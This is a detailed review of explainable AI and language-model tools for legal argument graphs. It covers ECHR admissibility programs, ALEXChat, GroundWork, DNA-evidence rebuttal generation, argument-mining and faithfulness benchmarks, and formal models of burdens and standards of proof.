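AF-XRAY takes a finished graph as input. *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) also builds the legal model, for cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and presents two programs. One predicts whether a state violated Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. The other advises applicants whether their case is admissible, meaning that the Court can consider it. The Court rejects about 90 percent of applications as inadmissible.

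Both programs use ANGELIC, a method developed at the University of Liverpool for turning an area of law into a tree. The verdict is at the top, followed by the legal issues, the factors that bear on each issue and, at the bottom, questions for the user. Each node has its own conditions for acceptance, which depend only on the nodes directly beneath it. For example, the Article 6 program accepts "the applicant was informed promptly" if the applicant received the information in the right language, got details of the case and learned what crime was alleged.

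Each node corresponds to the conclusion of an ASPIC+ argument, and the nodes beneath it are the premises. A node depends only on the nodes directly beneath it, so a developer can update the model after a new judgment by changing the node concerned.

The Article 6 program explains a verdict by printing a sentence for every node, more than 40 in the published example. Collenette and colleagues thought this was too much for applicants, so the admissibility program gives a shorter explanation when it advises against applying. It reports the answer that led to this advice, the related answers, and the chain of nodes from that answer up to the verdict. Atkinson, Bareham and colleagues give an example in *Tackling the Backlog*, from a version with 87 nodes and up to 74 questions. The program recommended not applying because the applicant, though a direct victim, had since received adequate redress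 and so no longer counted as a victim.

To test the Article 6 program, the researchers read the Court's judgments, recorded the factors in each case by hand, and compared the program's verdict with the Court's. They used ten cases from earlier work and 30 new ones, half of which involved a violation. The program was right in 39 of the 40, which they report as 97 percent. However, one case appears in both sets.

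Atkinson and colleagues compare this result with 84 percent for a machine-learning model on 80 Article 6 cases. The comparison favors their program because a person had already done the difficult work of classifying the facts. Some of the program's questions come close to asking for the verdict, such as "Was there equality of arms?", which means whether each side had a fair chance to present its case. Lawyers could dispute the answer at length, but the program accepts whatever the user enters. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their tool has no explanation for why a node at the bottom of the tree has its value.

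The program's single error shows that inspecting a node can help locate a mistake, but also that a node's wording can mislead. In Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina, the Court found a violation and the program did not. The researchers traced the error to one factor, about government delays, which they should not have entered. The published question for this factor is "Did the government cause any unreasonable delays?", but the program treats the factor as meaning that the government caused none. Anyone who took the question literally and answered yes would tell the program the opposite of what they meant. Collenette and colleagues attribute the error to a misdescription of the case and don't discuss the wording, but a user could catch the mismatch by comparing the question with the program's printed explanation.

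### Explaining rights through a chatbot

CrossJustice, an online system about the rights of suspects and accused people in the European Union, originally required users to select facts from a list, which is hard for people who don't know which facts matter legally. Its developers encoded the relevant EU directives, and the national laws that implement them, as rules in the programming language Prolog. The system uses these rules to work out which rights apply to the selected facts. An argumentation component then compares national law with the directive and flags differences that amount to a violation.

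Billi, Parenti and colleagues (2025) added a language model to this system in *ALEXChat*, which is a different system from ALEX. The user describes the situation in ordinary language, and the model extracts the legally relevant facts. The chatbot then presents the rights that apply under EU law, the reasons a particular right applies, and whether a given member state has implemented it properly. Finally, it lists conditions that could give the user other rights. For someone without a right to an interpreter, for example, this list would show what would have to be true for the answer to change, as the bottom row of John's table does.

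Billi and colleagues require all legal information to come from the rule-based system, so that the language model only translates. They report that giving the model separate instructions for the legal tasks and for the conversation significantly reduced its errors in reporting results, but they give no figures. If the model misses a fact in the user's story, the Prolog program will still apply its rules correctly, but to the wrong facts. Users should check the list of extracted facts before they read the explanation.

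### Setting one report aside

In *GroundWork*, the system that places Toulmin's six parts between a user and a language model, each node stores its text, its type, and the passage or part of the graph it came from. It also records whether the system extracted it from a document or someone added it later, and whether the user has confirmed, questioned or rejected it. If no document states a warrant, the system marks it as inferred, so the user knows there is no passage to check.

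The original extraction stays fixed, and users work on a separate graph that refers to it. The language model can propose nodes and links for this working graph, but they take effect only if a user accepts them.

One of the system's demonstrations features a fictional lawyer for the US Air Force, which had failed to report Devin Kelley's criminal record to the FBI. Kelley later bought firearms and carried out the mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas. The lawyer has six public documents and wants to test the families' claim that the failure to report caused the deaths.

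GroundWork finds mostly supporting evidence and only two objections, both of which put the responsibility on Kelley. The lawyer adds that Kelley passed a background check because his conviction was missing from the FBI's database, a fact that hurts her side. The system identifies eight existing pieces of evidence that this fact strengthens. She also adds the rebuttal that Kelley planned the attack himself, five years after his discharge and 600 miles from the original investigation.

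Then she sets aside all the evidence from an inspector general's report. This removes half the support for the claim, and the rest comes mainly from the trial court's findings and the government's own appeal brief. She now knows that discrediting the report would weaken the families' argument but would not leave it unsupported.

If the trial court relied on the inspector general's report for some of its findings, those findings are not independent support, and the count will be too high unless someone records the connection. The count also depends on how the language model assigns each piece of evidence to a side, though the user can overrule it. When the evidence changes, the count updates immediately and the system marks the old summary as out of date. But the language model writes the new summary, so nobody can verify it by repeating a fixed calculation, as they could with a grounded extension.

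### Which tools have lawyers tried?

The Liverpool admissibility tool has had the most testing with lawyers. Three lawyers who work with the Convention tried an early version. All three found it easy to use and thought it would save time. Two found its explanations sensible, and one thought it captured only some aspects of how lawyers decide admissibility.

Another 14 lawyers then tried a web version and answered a multiple-choice questionnaire. Almost all of them found it useful, and most thought that its explanations justified its decisions. Their comments were more critical. One wanted a one- or two-page checklist instead of a long series of questions, and another wanted references to the Court's key cases. The tool's explanations lack such source text, but Collenette and colleagues think they could easily add it by linking each node's conditions to the statute or case behind them.

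Respondents to these surveys gave their opinions of the admissibility tool, but the 97 percent accuracy figure is for the Article 6 program. The lawyers' approval is therefore not evidence that the admissibility tool gives correct advice. The researchers also did not test whether anyone would notice a faulty explanation.

GroundWork's developers interviewed four professionals, including one practicing attorney, in video sessions of about an hour. They recruited the participants through their own contacts and guided them through the system, so the study can't show how well a lawyer would use it without help. The AF-XRAY and ALEXChat papers report demonstrations but no user tests.

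The attorney who saw GroundWork said that lawyers always ask where a source comes from and how credible it is, and that a Supreme Court decision can outweigh any amount of support from lower courts. The graph doesn't include this assessment of sources. The attorney also wanted the freedom "to play around with things" rather than follow a rigid model.

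## How well do language models build legal argument graphs?

Prakken wrote more than forty rules by hand to model one dispute over a baseball. A language model can draft the nodes and links of a graph from the text of a judgment, and can also write arguments that no court has considered. It can make three kinds of error. An extraction error occurs when the model misreads, invents or leaves out a statement. A linking error occurs when it connects statements wrongly or leaves out a connection. An error of law occurs when it uses a wrong or irrelevant legal rule, which can happen even if it has read the facts correctly.

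ALEX, a system that writes counterarguments in Korean criminal cases, could make all three. Park, Choi and Park presented it in "Objection, your honor!" (*Artificial Intelligence and Law*, 2025). According to Park and Park, in *Structure-Aware Counterargument Generation via GraphRAG in DNA Evidence Cases*, ALEX retrieves legal text for a language model and builds networks of arguments from Toulmin-style structures. Cao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Explainable and Contestable Legal Reasoning*, add that it uses ASPIC+ to structure the interactions between opposing arguments, and that users can examine individual nodes.

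The two accounts are compatible, since Toulmin's model could describe the structure of each argument and ASPIC+ could describe the attacks between arguments. But neither account specifies an acceptance rule, and in the bicycle dispute, whether there was a winner depended on which rule was used. Neither account reports how accurate ALEX's graphs are.

### Rebuttals in DNA-evidence cases

Park and Park object that ALEX finds earlier reasoning mainly by similarity of meaning. They wanted to retrieve the structure of a rebuttal, meaning which finding a court used against which claim. Their August 2026 study covers 109 first-instance rulings in South Korean rape cases in which the court assessed DNA evidence. DNA can prove physical contact without proving a crime, so defendants often accept the match but dispute what it means, arguing, for example, that the DNA was transferred indirectly or that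 the contact was consensual.

The researchers wrote a list of such issues by hand, and GPT-5 did the rest of the graph building:

1. It extracted the defendant's main claims from the court's reasoning and assigned each case to an issue on the list.
2. It extracted the court's findings and the evidence for them.
3. It connected these statements with the inference, conflict and preference nodes of the Argument Interchange Format, and labeled each inference with one of seventeen argument schemes.

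Graphs of 79 rulings went into a database, where cases on the same issue share a node. The other 30 rulings were for testing. Three of the test graphs contained no rebuttal by the court, and the remaining 27 yielded 36 claims by defendants and 45 rebuttals by courts.

For each of the 36 claims, the system finds the three most similar arguments in the database and collects the rebuttals that courts used against them. A language model then receives the claim, those rebuttals and a short list of evidence the researchers compiled by hand, and must write exactly three rebuttals. A scoring program pairs these with the court's rebuttals. A pair counts as a match if its similarity score is at least 0.6. Conclusions contribute 70 percent of the score and premises 30 percent.

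Park and Park tested three models, running each five times. On average, gpt-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b each matched 34.8 of the 45 court rebuttals, and llama-4-maverick matched 34.6. Recall, the share of the court's rebuttals that a model reproduced, was about 0.77. Precision, the share of the model's rebuttals that matched one of the court's, was about 0.32.

Precision is low mostly because of the test's design. Every run produces 108 rebuttals, but only 45 court rebuttals are available to match, so precision can't exceed 45/108, or 0.417. The actual maximum is slightly lower because one claim has four court rebuttals and the model is allowed only three. Precision also adds no information beyond recall, since it always equals recall multiplied by 0.417. About 73 rebuttals in each run matched nothing. Some may be sound arguments that the court had no need to make and others may be nonsense,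 but the scores don't distinguish them.

A bigger limitation is that GPT-5 also built the 30 reference graphs, and nobody annotated them by hand. A recall of 0.77 therefore means the models reproduced about three-quarters of the rebuttals that GPT-5 found in the judgments. A model lost no points for missing a rebuttal that GPT-5 also missed, and it could earn credit for a rebuttal the court never made if GPT-5 had made the same error. Software checked GPT-5's output for duplicates, missing fields and invalid labels, but a misreading of a judgment can pass these checks. A lawyer could annotate even a sample of the test rulings to find out how much this matters.

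The study also leaves open whether the graphs help. Park and Park conclude that retrieving structures probably contributes more to performance than the choice of model, but they compared only models and never ran the same models without the graphs. Their retrieval still depends mostly on similarity in meaning between premises and between conclusions, which makes up 70 percent of the ranking score. The argument scheme, type of evidence and legal issue contribute 10 percent each.

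The reported failures are more informative than the averages. In one case, the evidence concerned DNA on the defendant's hands, and the models' rebuttal addressed his account of what he had physically done. The court's rebuttal in the reference graph was that he had committed attempted rape. The two rebuttals are closely related, but they didn't match because the first states a fact and the second a legal classification. Toulmin's layout would require a warrant to get from the fact to the classification.

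In another case, the defendant said that the intercourse was consensual, and the list of evidence was empty. gpt-oss-120b usually just said that the victim had not consented, which was on topic but too far from the court's wording to count. The other two models sometimes borrowed a phrase from earlier cases about taking advantage of a victim's inability to resist. This could bring their answers closer to the court's wording even though the evidence they received didn't support it, so a similarity score can be higher for an answer that includes a fact from a different case.

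GPT-5 judged that the court had rebutted all 36 test claims. The models therefore never had to recognize that a defendant was right, and they could not have said so because they were instructed to write three rebuttals.

### Checking a machine's reading against experts'

Legal argument mining is the task of finding the arguments in a legal text and working out how they connect. *Legal Argument Mining*, a survey by Liepiņa, Galloni and colleagues, describes the usual steps. A program first picks out the sentences that contain arguments, then marks the boundaries of each component and classifies it, for instance as a premise or a conclusion, and finally predicts the relations between components. Of the 21 studies selected for the survey, only seven used large language models, and the others used smaller models of an earlier generation.

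In *Contemporary LLMs struggle with extracting formal legal arguments*, Held and Habernal (2025) compared Flan-T5-XXL, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with a much smaller model, a version of RoBERTa trained on legal text. They used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights that legal experts had annotated with 15 types of argument, such as applying the law to the facts, citing the Court's precedents and distinguishing a precedent. Each model had to copy out a paragraph, mark the arguments in it and name their types.

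The F1 scores below combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1. They come from the best setup of each model that Held and Habernal analyzed by argument type.

| Task | RoBERTa | Flan-T5-XXL | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling arguments from other text | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Naming the type, weighted by how common each type is | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Naming the type, with every type counting equally | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
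| Recognizing that the court is distinguishing a precedent | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

All three models were nearly perfect at detecting that a passage contains an argument but much worse at classifying the argument, especially for rare types. The test set contained one example each of overruling, textual interpretation and systematic interpretation, and every model missed all three.

The last row matters most for an argument graph. In ASPIC+, distinguishing a precedent is usually an undercutting attack. A graph built with Llama 3.3 would miss or mislabel most of these attacks, making the precedents look stronger than the court considered them. However, the exact score is not reliable because the test set contains only 16 such passages.

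In Held and Habernal's experiments, Llama 3.3 reached a weighted score of 0.70 after fine-tuning (extra training) on annotated judgments. Without fine-tuning, and with four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 0.37. Giving the fine-tuned model the four preceding paragraphs raised its score slightly, to 0.73, but adding the experts' annotation guidelines lowered it to 0.64. Held and Habernal had expected both longer context and better instructions to help, since human annotators need them. When the fine-tuned model had to process a whole judgment at once, it followed the required output format only about 60 percent of the time.

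The review *Structural Dilemmas and Developmental Pathways of Legal Argument Mining* (May 2026) still cites this result as evidence that language models trail RoBERTa on fine-grained types. The result is weak evidence about current systems, because the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters and ran in compressed form. *ArgBench* (2026), which tests five families of language models on 46 argumentation tasks, found that larger models do better, particularly at mining arguments and reasoning about them. Its tasks aren't specific to law, but its results give some reason to expect that newer models would catch up with RoBERTa.

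Errors also accumulate from one step to the next. If three successive steps are each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 percent of the time. *A Multi Agent LLM Pipeline for Argument Mining on Legal Judgments*, a thesis from the University of Bologna, examines this problem using Gemini and Gemma models on judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union. It tests each step on correct input, then runs the whole sequence so that earlier mistakes affect later steps. The thesis concludes that developers should evaluate the complete system as well as its parts. A high score for spotting arguments is therefore weak evidence that the finished graph is accurate.

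### When the nodes are right and the link is wrong

Researchers have studied links less than components, and many datasets record only premises and conclusions. Liepiņa and colleagues describe one exception, a set of EU judgments annotated with five relations: support from premises, support from failure, rebuttal, undercutting and rephrasing. A system limited to "support" and "attack" could not mark John's bad faith in the bicycle dispute as an undercutting attack.

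*Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested linking more directly. Language models had to write HYPO's three-step argument for trade-secrets cases, taking both sides and citing one precedent for each. The models received each case as a list of labeled factors, so they didn't have to extract anything from prose. Each test used 30 sets of three synthetic cases.

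In the standard test, Zhang and colleagues counted a factor as invented if the model assigned it to a case that didn't have it. The first column below is 100 percent minus invented factors as a percentage of real ones. The second is the percentage of real factors that the model mentioned. The third comes from a separate test in which the present case had no factor in common with either precedent, and the prompt told the model to say so and stop.

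| Model | Avoided inventing factors | Used the available factors | Stopped when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 85.2% | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 42.5% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.0% | 54.0% | 15 of 30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96.5% | 69.5% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.4% | 77.5% | 1 of 30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4% | 64.6% | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen-QWQ-32B | 91.7% | 61.4% | 17 of 30 |
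| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.4% | 72.6% | 7 of 30 |

The models rarely invented factors but often left them out. The second column exaggerates this problem somewhat, because it counts every factor in all three cases, and a good lawyer would not mention all of them. Still, GPT-4o-mini used fewer than half of the factors. A further test swapped the two precedents, so the models had to work out which one favored which side. Seven of the eight models then used fewer factors, and GPT-4o's share fell to 76.6 percent.

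The third column shows a linking problem that does not appear in the first. When GPT-4o failed to stop, it argued from precedent using factors that were in the present case, such as the defendant's use of deception, but not in the precedents. It still scored 99.2 percent on this test for avoiding invented factors, because each factor it cited belonged to the case it named. In a graph of such an argument, every node would be accurate, but the analogy connecting them would be baseless.

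DeepSeek's model made a worse mistake. It correctly wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases had nothing in common, but then wrote that the present case and a precedent shared two factors and argued from them.

These scores depend on GPT-4.1, which identified the factors in each argument. Zhang and colleagues report that it was highly accurate in their spot checks. One of them, Kevin Ashley, also built HYPO with Rissland. In *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation* (2026), he calls the older knowledge-based programs "passé" but thinks their argument schemes can still guide language models, either as prompts or as parts of a hybrid system. A hybrid could use ordinary software to compare the two lists of factors before prompting a model to write anything, which would make the stopping test trivial.

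### Letting a language model decide who wins

Once an argument graph is built, a system must work out which of its arguments to accept. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tests whether language models can do this without help. Its puzzles involve witnesses, whom the reader should believe unless someone testifies that they are lying. In the simplest puzzle, Alice says that the train is late and Bob says that Alice is lying, so the reader should not believe that the train is late. If a third witness says that Bob is lying, the reader should believe Alice again.

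In a single chain of this kind, the first statement is acceptable if the number of witnesses is odd. The researchers generated chains of up to 25 witnesses and varied the names and statements so that models couldn't have memorized the answers. Random guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Model | Correct answers on single chains |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 100% (75 puzzles) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3% |
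| GPT-4o | 72.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.4% |

Most models tended to accept the first statement whether or not it survived. In a published example, GPT-4o-mini got even the two-witness puzzle wrong. It answered that Alice should be believed because nothing supported Bob's accusation, but under the prompt's rule an accusation is enough.

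Harder puzzles have several chains that attack the first statement separately. Suppose Alice says that the train was late, Bob and Charlie both say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Dan's statement defeats Charlie's, but nobody challenges Bob's, so Alice's statement fails. GPT-4o followed the chain from Dan through Charlie to Alice, but left Bob out of its final step and wrongly concluded that the train was late. It answered correctly when the same testimony appeared in reverse order.

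The correct answer to these branching puzzles is "no" about 91 percent of the time, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 91 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 86.8 percent of them and GPT-4o on 51.8 percent. When GPT-4o accepted a statement, it was correct only about 15 percent of the time. (The published table labels the 15 percent figure as recall, but the accuracy score is consistent only with precision.) o1-preview, an early reasoning model, attempted 262 puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed. It solved 240, and in every error it accepted a statement it should have rejected.

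Steging and colleagues expected that newer models might solve puzzles of this size, and designed the test so that the puzzles can be made larger as models improve. But a legal AI system doesn't need to rely on a language model to solve them, because a short program that applies the grounded rule gets every one of these puzzles right and gives the same answer whatever order the witnesses appear in. The best practical reason to combine a language model with ASPIC+ is that the model can draft the nodes and links while ordinary software calculates the result.

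Splitting the work between the model and the software removes only errors of calculation. If the model leaves Bob's accusation out of the graph, the software will still accept Alice's statement.

### Errors of law

The puzzles have no legal content, and the trade-secrets tests supply the law in the prompt. *COURTREASONER* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to a judge's work. For each of 50 American court opinions, the researchers gave language-model agents the facts, the legal question and the side to argue for, and asked them to write the entire reasoning section, with citations. They tested Gemini Deep Research, GPT-4o Deep Research, OpenAI's o3 with web search, the open-source agent open-deep-research, and their own system, Open-RAG, which searches 6.7 million cases.

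Lawyers and paralegals graded 292 outputs on whether the citations were relevant, whether the model correctly identified the conditions of each cited rule, and whether the conclusions followed from the law and the facts. More than 60 percent of the outputs contained invalid arguments, and more than 53 percent had irrelevant citations.

These figures describe whole documents, which averaged from about 1,000 words for o3 to 5,000 for Gemini, so they don't mean that 60 percent of the arguments were invalid. On the ordinary task, GPT-4o Deep Research averaged 3.08 out of 4 for the validity of its arguments, and 88 percent of its outputs scored 3 or 4. The headline rate also includes deliberately difficult versions of the task. When the researchers deleted the fact that had mattered most to the court and asked the agent to reach the same outcome, GPT-4o's validity score fell to 2.65. Part of that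 drop may reflect the weaker case, which a human lawyer would also have found harder to argue.

In Han and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's validity score was 2.25 when it argued for the side that had lost. This is worrying because argument graphs are supposed to represent both sides, and weaker arguments for the losing party would make the original decision look better supported than it was. The sample was small, however. Han and colleagues describe 50 such outputs, but their published percentages are impossible with 50 outputs and consistent with 12.

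The examples include several kinds of error. In State v. Kony, GPT-4o's account of an expert's testimony included the words "vast majority", which the expert had not said. In Fischer v. City of Sioux Falls, GPT-4o correctly stated that gross negligence and willful misconduct mean the same thing in South Dakota, but cited no authority. In Visser v. Auto Alley, o3 analyzed whether a judgment was enforceable. That question was not before the court, because the parties had agreed to the judgment and the court had noted that such judgments can't be appealed.

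Language models could not reliably grade this work either. Claude 3.7's scores for argument validity correlated with the human graders' scores at 0.81 when GPT-4o argued for the losing side, but did not correlate with them on the ordinary task.

### Results from newer models

GPT 5.4 is the most recent model that any of these studies names as a test subject. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, used several kinds of prompt to have it forecast outcomes and examined the reasoning it gave. The model's legal reasoning was "far from ideal", and human graders were stricter than the language models grading the same answers.

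*Judge AI* (2026) is more favorable. It compares decisions by a GPT model with those of 31 judges and a group of law students. The researchers found no legal errors of the type they looked for in the model's decisions, while the judges had an error rate of roughly 10 percent. However, the judges had only an hour to decide, and in a group of 31, a few mistakes are enough to produce that rate. The model cited precedent in 99 percent of its decisions, compared with 61 percent for the judges. These citations would give a graph plenty of backing to display, though they aren't necessarily relevant.

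Neither study tested models on building graphs. The failure rates of GPT-4o and Llama 3 probably overstate how often current models make the same mistakes, but a model's ability to write a well-reasoned opinion doesn't show how accurately it would map someone else's. To measure that accuracy, researchers would need to have current models graph judgments that experts had already annotated, including the links between arguments.

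### Which mistakes can a reader catch?

A reader who opens such a graph has a good chance of finding some of these errors and almost no chance of finding others.

| Kind of error | Example | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction: altered statement | "Vast majority" added to an expert's testimony | Comparing the node with the source passage |
| Extraction: missing statement | Llama 3 8B omits a factor that the case and the precedent share | Rereading the source |
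| Extraction: wrong type | Llama 3.3 fails to recognize that a court is distinguishing a precedent | Reading the passage with some legal training |
| Linking: false link | An analogy between cases with nothing in common | Comparing the factors of the two cases |
| Linking: missing link | GPT-4o leaves Bob's accusation out of account | Noticing that Bob's node attacks nothing, if he has a node |
| Law: no authority | The statement about gross negligence | Seeing that the source field is empty |
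| Law: wrong question | o3 analyzes a judgment that nobody can appeal | Knowing the law |

Someone without legal training could catch the altered statement, the false analogy and the missing authority, as long as each node links to its source. These errors are easier to miss in prose. For example, DeepSeek's false claim about shared factors sounds normal in a sentence, but a reader can see that it is wrong by checking it against the two lists of factors.

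Omissions are harder to spot, although some leave a visible gap. In one of the DNA cases, the court held that the absence of the defendant's DNA did not clear him. gpt-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b usually included the court's reason, that the victim had washed afterward. llama-4-maverick sometimes wrote only that missing DNA does not rule out the crime. Even a reader who had never seen the ruling could notice that this node lacks a reason. But if a model omits one of the defendant's claims altogether, the reader has no incomplete node to notice. Software could highlight the passages of a judgment that no node refers to, so that the reader would have to check only those.

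These checks would not catch the error in Visser. Each statement about enforceability could have an accurate source and a valid link to the next, and the graph would still address a question that the court had no power to consider. Only a lawyer is likely to notice such an error, and lawyers don't always agree on them. Two of CourtReasoner's graders agreed 76 percent of the time on the validity of GPT-4o's arguments on the ordinary task.

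## What does a finished argument graph fail to show?

John's lawyer can open every node in the bicycle graph, but if she received it as a finished document, nothing she does to it will change the result. Cao and colleagues object that legal systems such as ALEX, the Korean criminal-law system, mostly produce static structures like this for inspection after the fact. The systems typically can't weigh conflicting arguments numerically or update the final judgment when a user changes a weight or a link.

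This complaint combines three criticisms: users can't edit the graph, it doesn't assign numerical strengths, and it is detached from the decision. A system can have one of these faults without the others.

### Editing the graph

The criticism that readers can't edit a finished graph is fair if they receive it as a picture or a printed appendix. It doesn't apply to ASPIC+ itself, because anyone who has the rules, premises, ordering and acceptance rule can add a premise and run the calculation again.

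If John found a dealer to testify that the agreed €25 was a fair price, for instance, an analyst could add the testimony as an ordinary premise and a defeasible rule leading from it to the conclusion that r4, the rule for inferring bad faith from the price, does not apply. The grounded verdict would then change from "Mary is the owner" to "undecided".

Before ASPIC+ existed, legal software could already calculate which statements were justified at a given point in a discussion. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe ArguMed, a 1999 program by Verheij that did this from the statements and reasons users entered. In Prakken's 2005 framework for persuasion dialogues, there is likewise a current winner at every stage, determined by whether the opening claim survives the replies made so far.

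A litigant who receives the graph's nodes without the ordering and the acceptance rule can't repeat the calculation or vary it. If she receives everything, she can edit the graph and get a different answer on her own computer, but the decision changes only if the person or body responsible for it agrees to consider her edits, which is a matter of procedure rather than software.

### Does the law need numbers?

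The lack of numbers does not seem to be a defect when legal rules conflict. Lawyers resolve many such conflicts with three old principles: prefer the law from the higher authority, the more specific law, and the more recent law. Each principle produces a ranking, which ASPIC+ can use directly. Once a national statute is ranked above a local by-law, a number for how far it outweighs the by-law would add no useful information.

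In the 1990s, Jaap Hage's Reason-Based Logic treated the weighing of reasons in a similar way. Someone has to state that certain reasons for a conclusion outweigh the reasons against it; otherwise the conflict stays unresolved and no conclusion follows. This is useful to an auditor because it shows that a judgment about priority is missing. A program that assigned each reason a number would probably have reached a conclusion anyway.

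Designers who attach numbers to reasons may also be tempted to add them together, which can give the wrong result. In Prakken's example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be so pleasant that they are a reason to go.

The charge is stronger when the dispute is about evidence. Suppose a man accused of a killing offers evidence of self-defense. The prosecutor's evidence against self-defense is considerably stronger, but it still leaves a reasonable doubt, so the court must acquit. In Dung's theory an attack either succeeds or fails, so a program that lets the stronger argument win would convict. To get the right verdict, an analyst would have to record that the two arguments defeat each other, as if they were equally strong.

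The graph therefore needs a way to express how much stronger one argument is than another, though words may be enough. A 1996 program by Freeman and Farley graded arguments as valid, strong, credible or weak. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt required at least one strong argument that defeated all the other side's rebuttals, while a lower standard required only a credible one.

### Arguments that nobody entered

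A finished argument graph does not show whether a node has no attackers because nobody could answer it or because nobody tried. Suppose Mary's insurer paid her for the stolen bicycle, and her policy transferred ownership to the insurer when it paid. If neither Mary nor John mentioned this, their graph would show the wrong owner, even if every node passed inspection.

Some evidence suggests that missing arguments affect outcomes. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had language models argue real appeals before other language models acting as judges. In one test, two copies of the same model argued against each other, and only one had seen a summary of the arguments made in the real case. That copy won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51 to 68 percent. The effect was small, and only one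 of the eight differences was statistically significant on its own.

Counting arguments is not a reliable way to check for omissions. Two research assistants counted the separate arguments in 50 of these submissions and agreed on the number for only one of them.

Templates can expose some gaps. Researchers who model criminal evidence compare each side's story with a standard pattern, in which a motive leads to an act and the act has consequences. If one story includes a motive for its suspect, such as a fight with the victim, and the other includes none, the second story is visibly incomplete. But a template, like Walton's critical questions, exposes only the gaps its designer anticipated.

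Some arguments are missing from a finished graph because they did not exist when the case was decided. Berman and Hafner studied a series of New York cases about passengers injured in car accidents outside the state. If a New York driver crashed in Ontario, Ontario law barred the passenger from suing, but New York law could allow it. The courts at first applied the law of the place where the accident happened, then gradually moved to weighing all the circumstances. Even an accurate graph of the reasoning in an early case could be a poor guide to what a court would decide later.

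### Why one argument outranks another

ASPIC+ takes its ranking of arguments as given, so a finished graph may show that Mary's claim outranks John's but not why. Researchers have tried to derive these rankings from precedents such as Keeble. In that case, a pond owner who made his living from ducks set up a decoy to attract them, and the defendant fired a gun to scare them away. The court found for the pond owner.

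On one analysis, this decision promoted economic benefit and the protection of property, while a decision for the defendant would have promoted legal certainty, because the owner had not yet caught the ducks. The case therefore shows that the first two values together outrank certainty. If both favor the plaintiff in a later case, and only certainty favors the defendant, the plaintiff should win again.

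Bench-Capon and colleagues express this reasoning as an argument scheme that can be formalized in ASPIC+. The preference then has premises of its own, which a lawyer can attack. But those premises depend on how someone reads the case. In the same analysis, they conclude that no value favored Post in the fox case, because he wasn't hunting for a living, hadn't caught the fox and was on open land. Yet Judge Livingston, in his dissent, argued for Post partly because he wanted to encourage people to kill foxes.

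### One graph, two verdicts

Burdens of proof are a more serious omission, because they can decide a case when the arguments don't. The two disputes below have the same structure, and the evidence about the exception is evenly balanced in both.

| | Contract | Killing |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The contract is binding | The accused is guilty of manslaughter |
| Exception | The person who accepted the offer was insane | The accused acted in self-defense |
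| Reply | The person was sane | It was not self-defense |
| Who wins | The party making the main claim | The party raising the exception |

In both disputes, the exception defeats the main claim, and the exception and the reply defeat each other. The grounded extension contains none of the three arguments. One preferred extension contains the main claim and the reply, and the other contains the exception. ASPIC+ therefore gives the same result for both disputes, although they have different answers in law.

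The difference comes from the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the court to the required standard. Under Dutch and Italian law, whoever alleges insanity in a contract case has this burden, so the allegation fails if the evidence is balanced. In criminal cases, an accused who claims self-defense usually has only a burden of production, which is the duty to bring some evidence for the claim. Once he has done so, the prosecution must persuade the court that he did not act in self-defense, and it fails if the evidence is balanced.

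### Carneades and standards of proof

Carneades, an argumentation system that Thomas Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2007, represents these differences by giving each statement its own standard of proof. A Carneades argument has premises, exceptions and a conclusion, and it counts either for or against a statement. The argument is applicable if every premise is a fact or an acceptable conclusion of another argument, and no exception is a fact or an acceptable conclusion.

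An audience, such as a judge, supplies the facts, a weight for each argument, and three thresholds: α, β and γ. Let w⁺ be the weight of the strongest applicable argument for a statement, and w⁻ the weight of the strongest one against it. The standards are then:

- Preponderance of the evidence: w⁺ > w⁻.
- Clear and convincing evidence: w⁺ > w⁻, w⁺ > α and w⁺ − w⁻ > β.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: all of these conditions, and w⁻ < γ.

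Suppose the low price is an argument of weight 0.7 that John bought in bad faith, and the receipt the seller showed him is an argument of weight 0.4 that he didn't. Let α = 0.6, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.3. Bad faith meets the first two standards, because 0.7 exceeds both 0.4 and 0.6, and the difference of 0.3 exceeds 0.2. It fails the third because 0.4 is not below 0.3. Mary could therefore prove bad faith in a civil claim for her bicycle, but a prosecutor could not prove it beyond reasonable doubt on the same evidence.

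These definitions compare only the strongest argument on each side. Three independent witnesses weighted 0.4 each would lose to one opposing witness weighted 0.5, unless someone first combined the three testimonies into one argument. The formulas also don't show why the audience gave the price a weight of 0.7, which an auditor would want to know.

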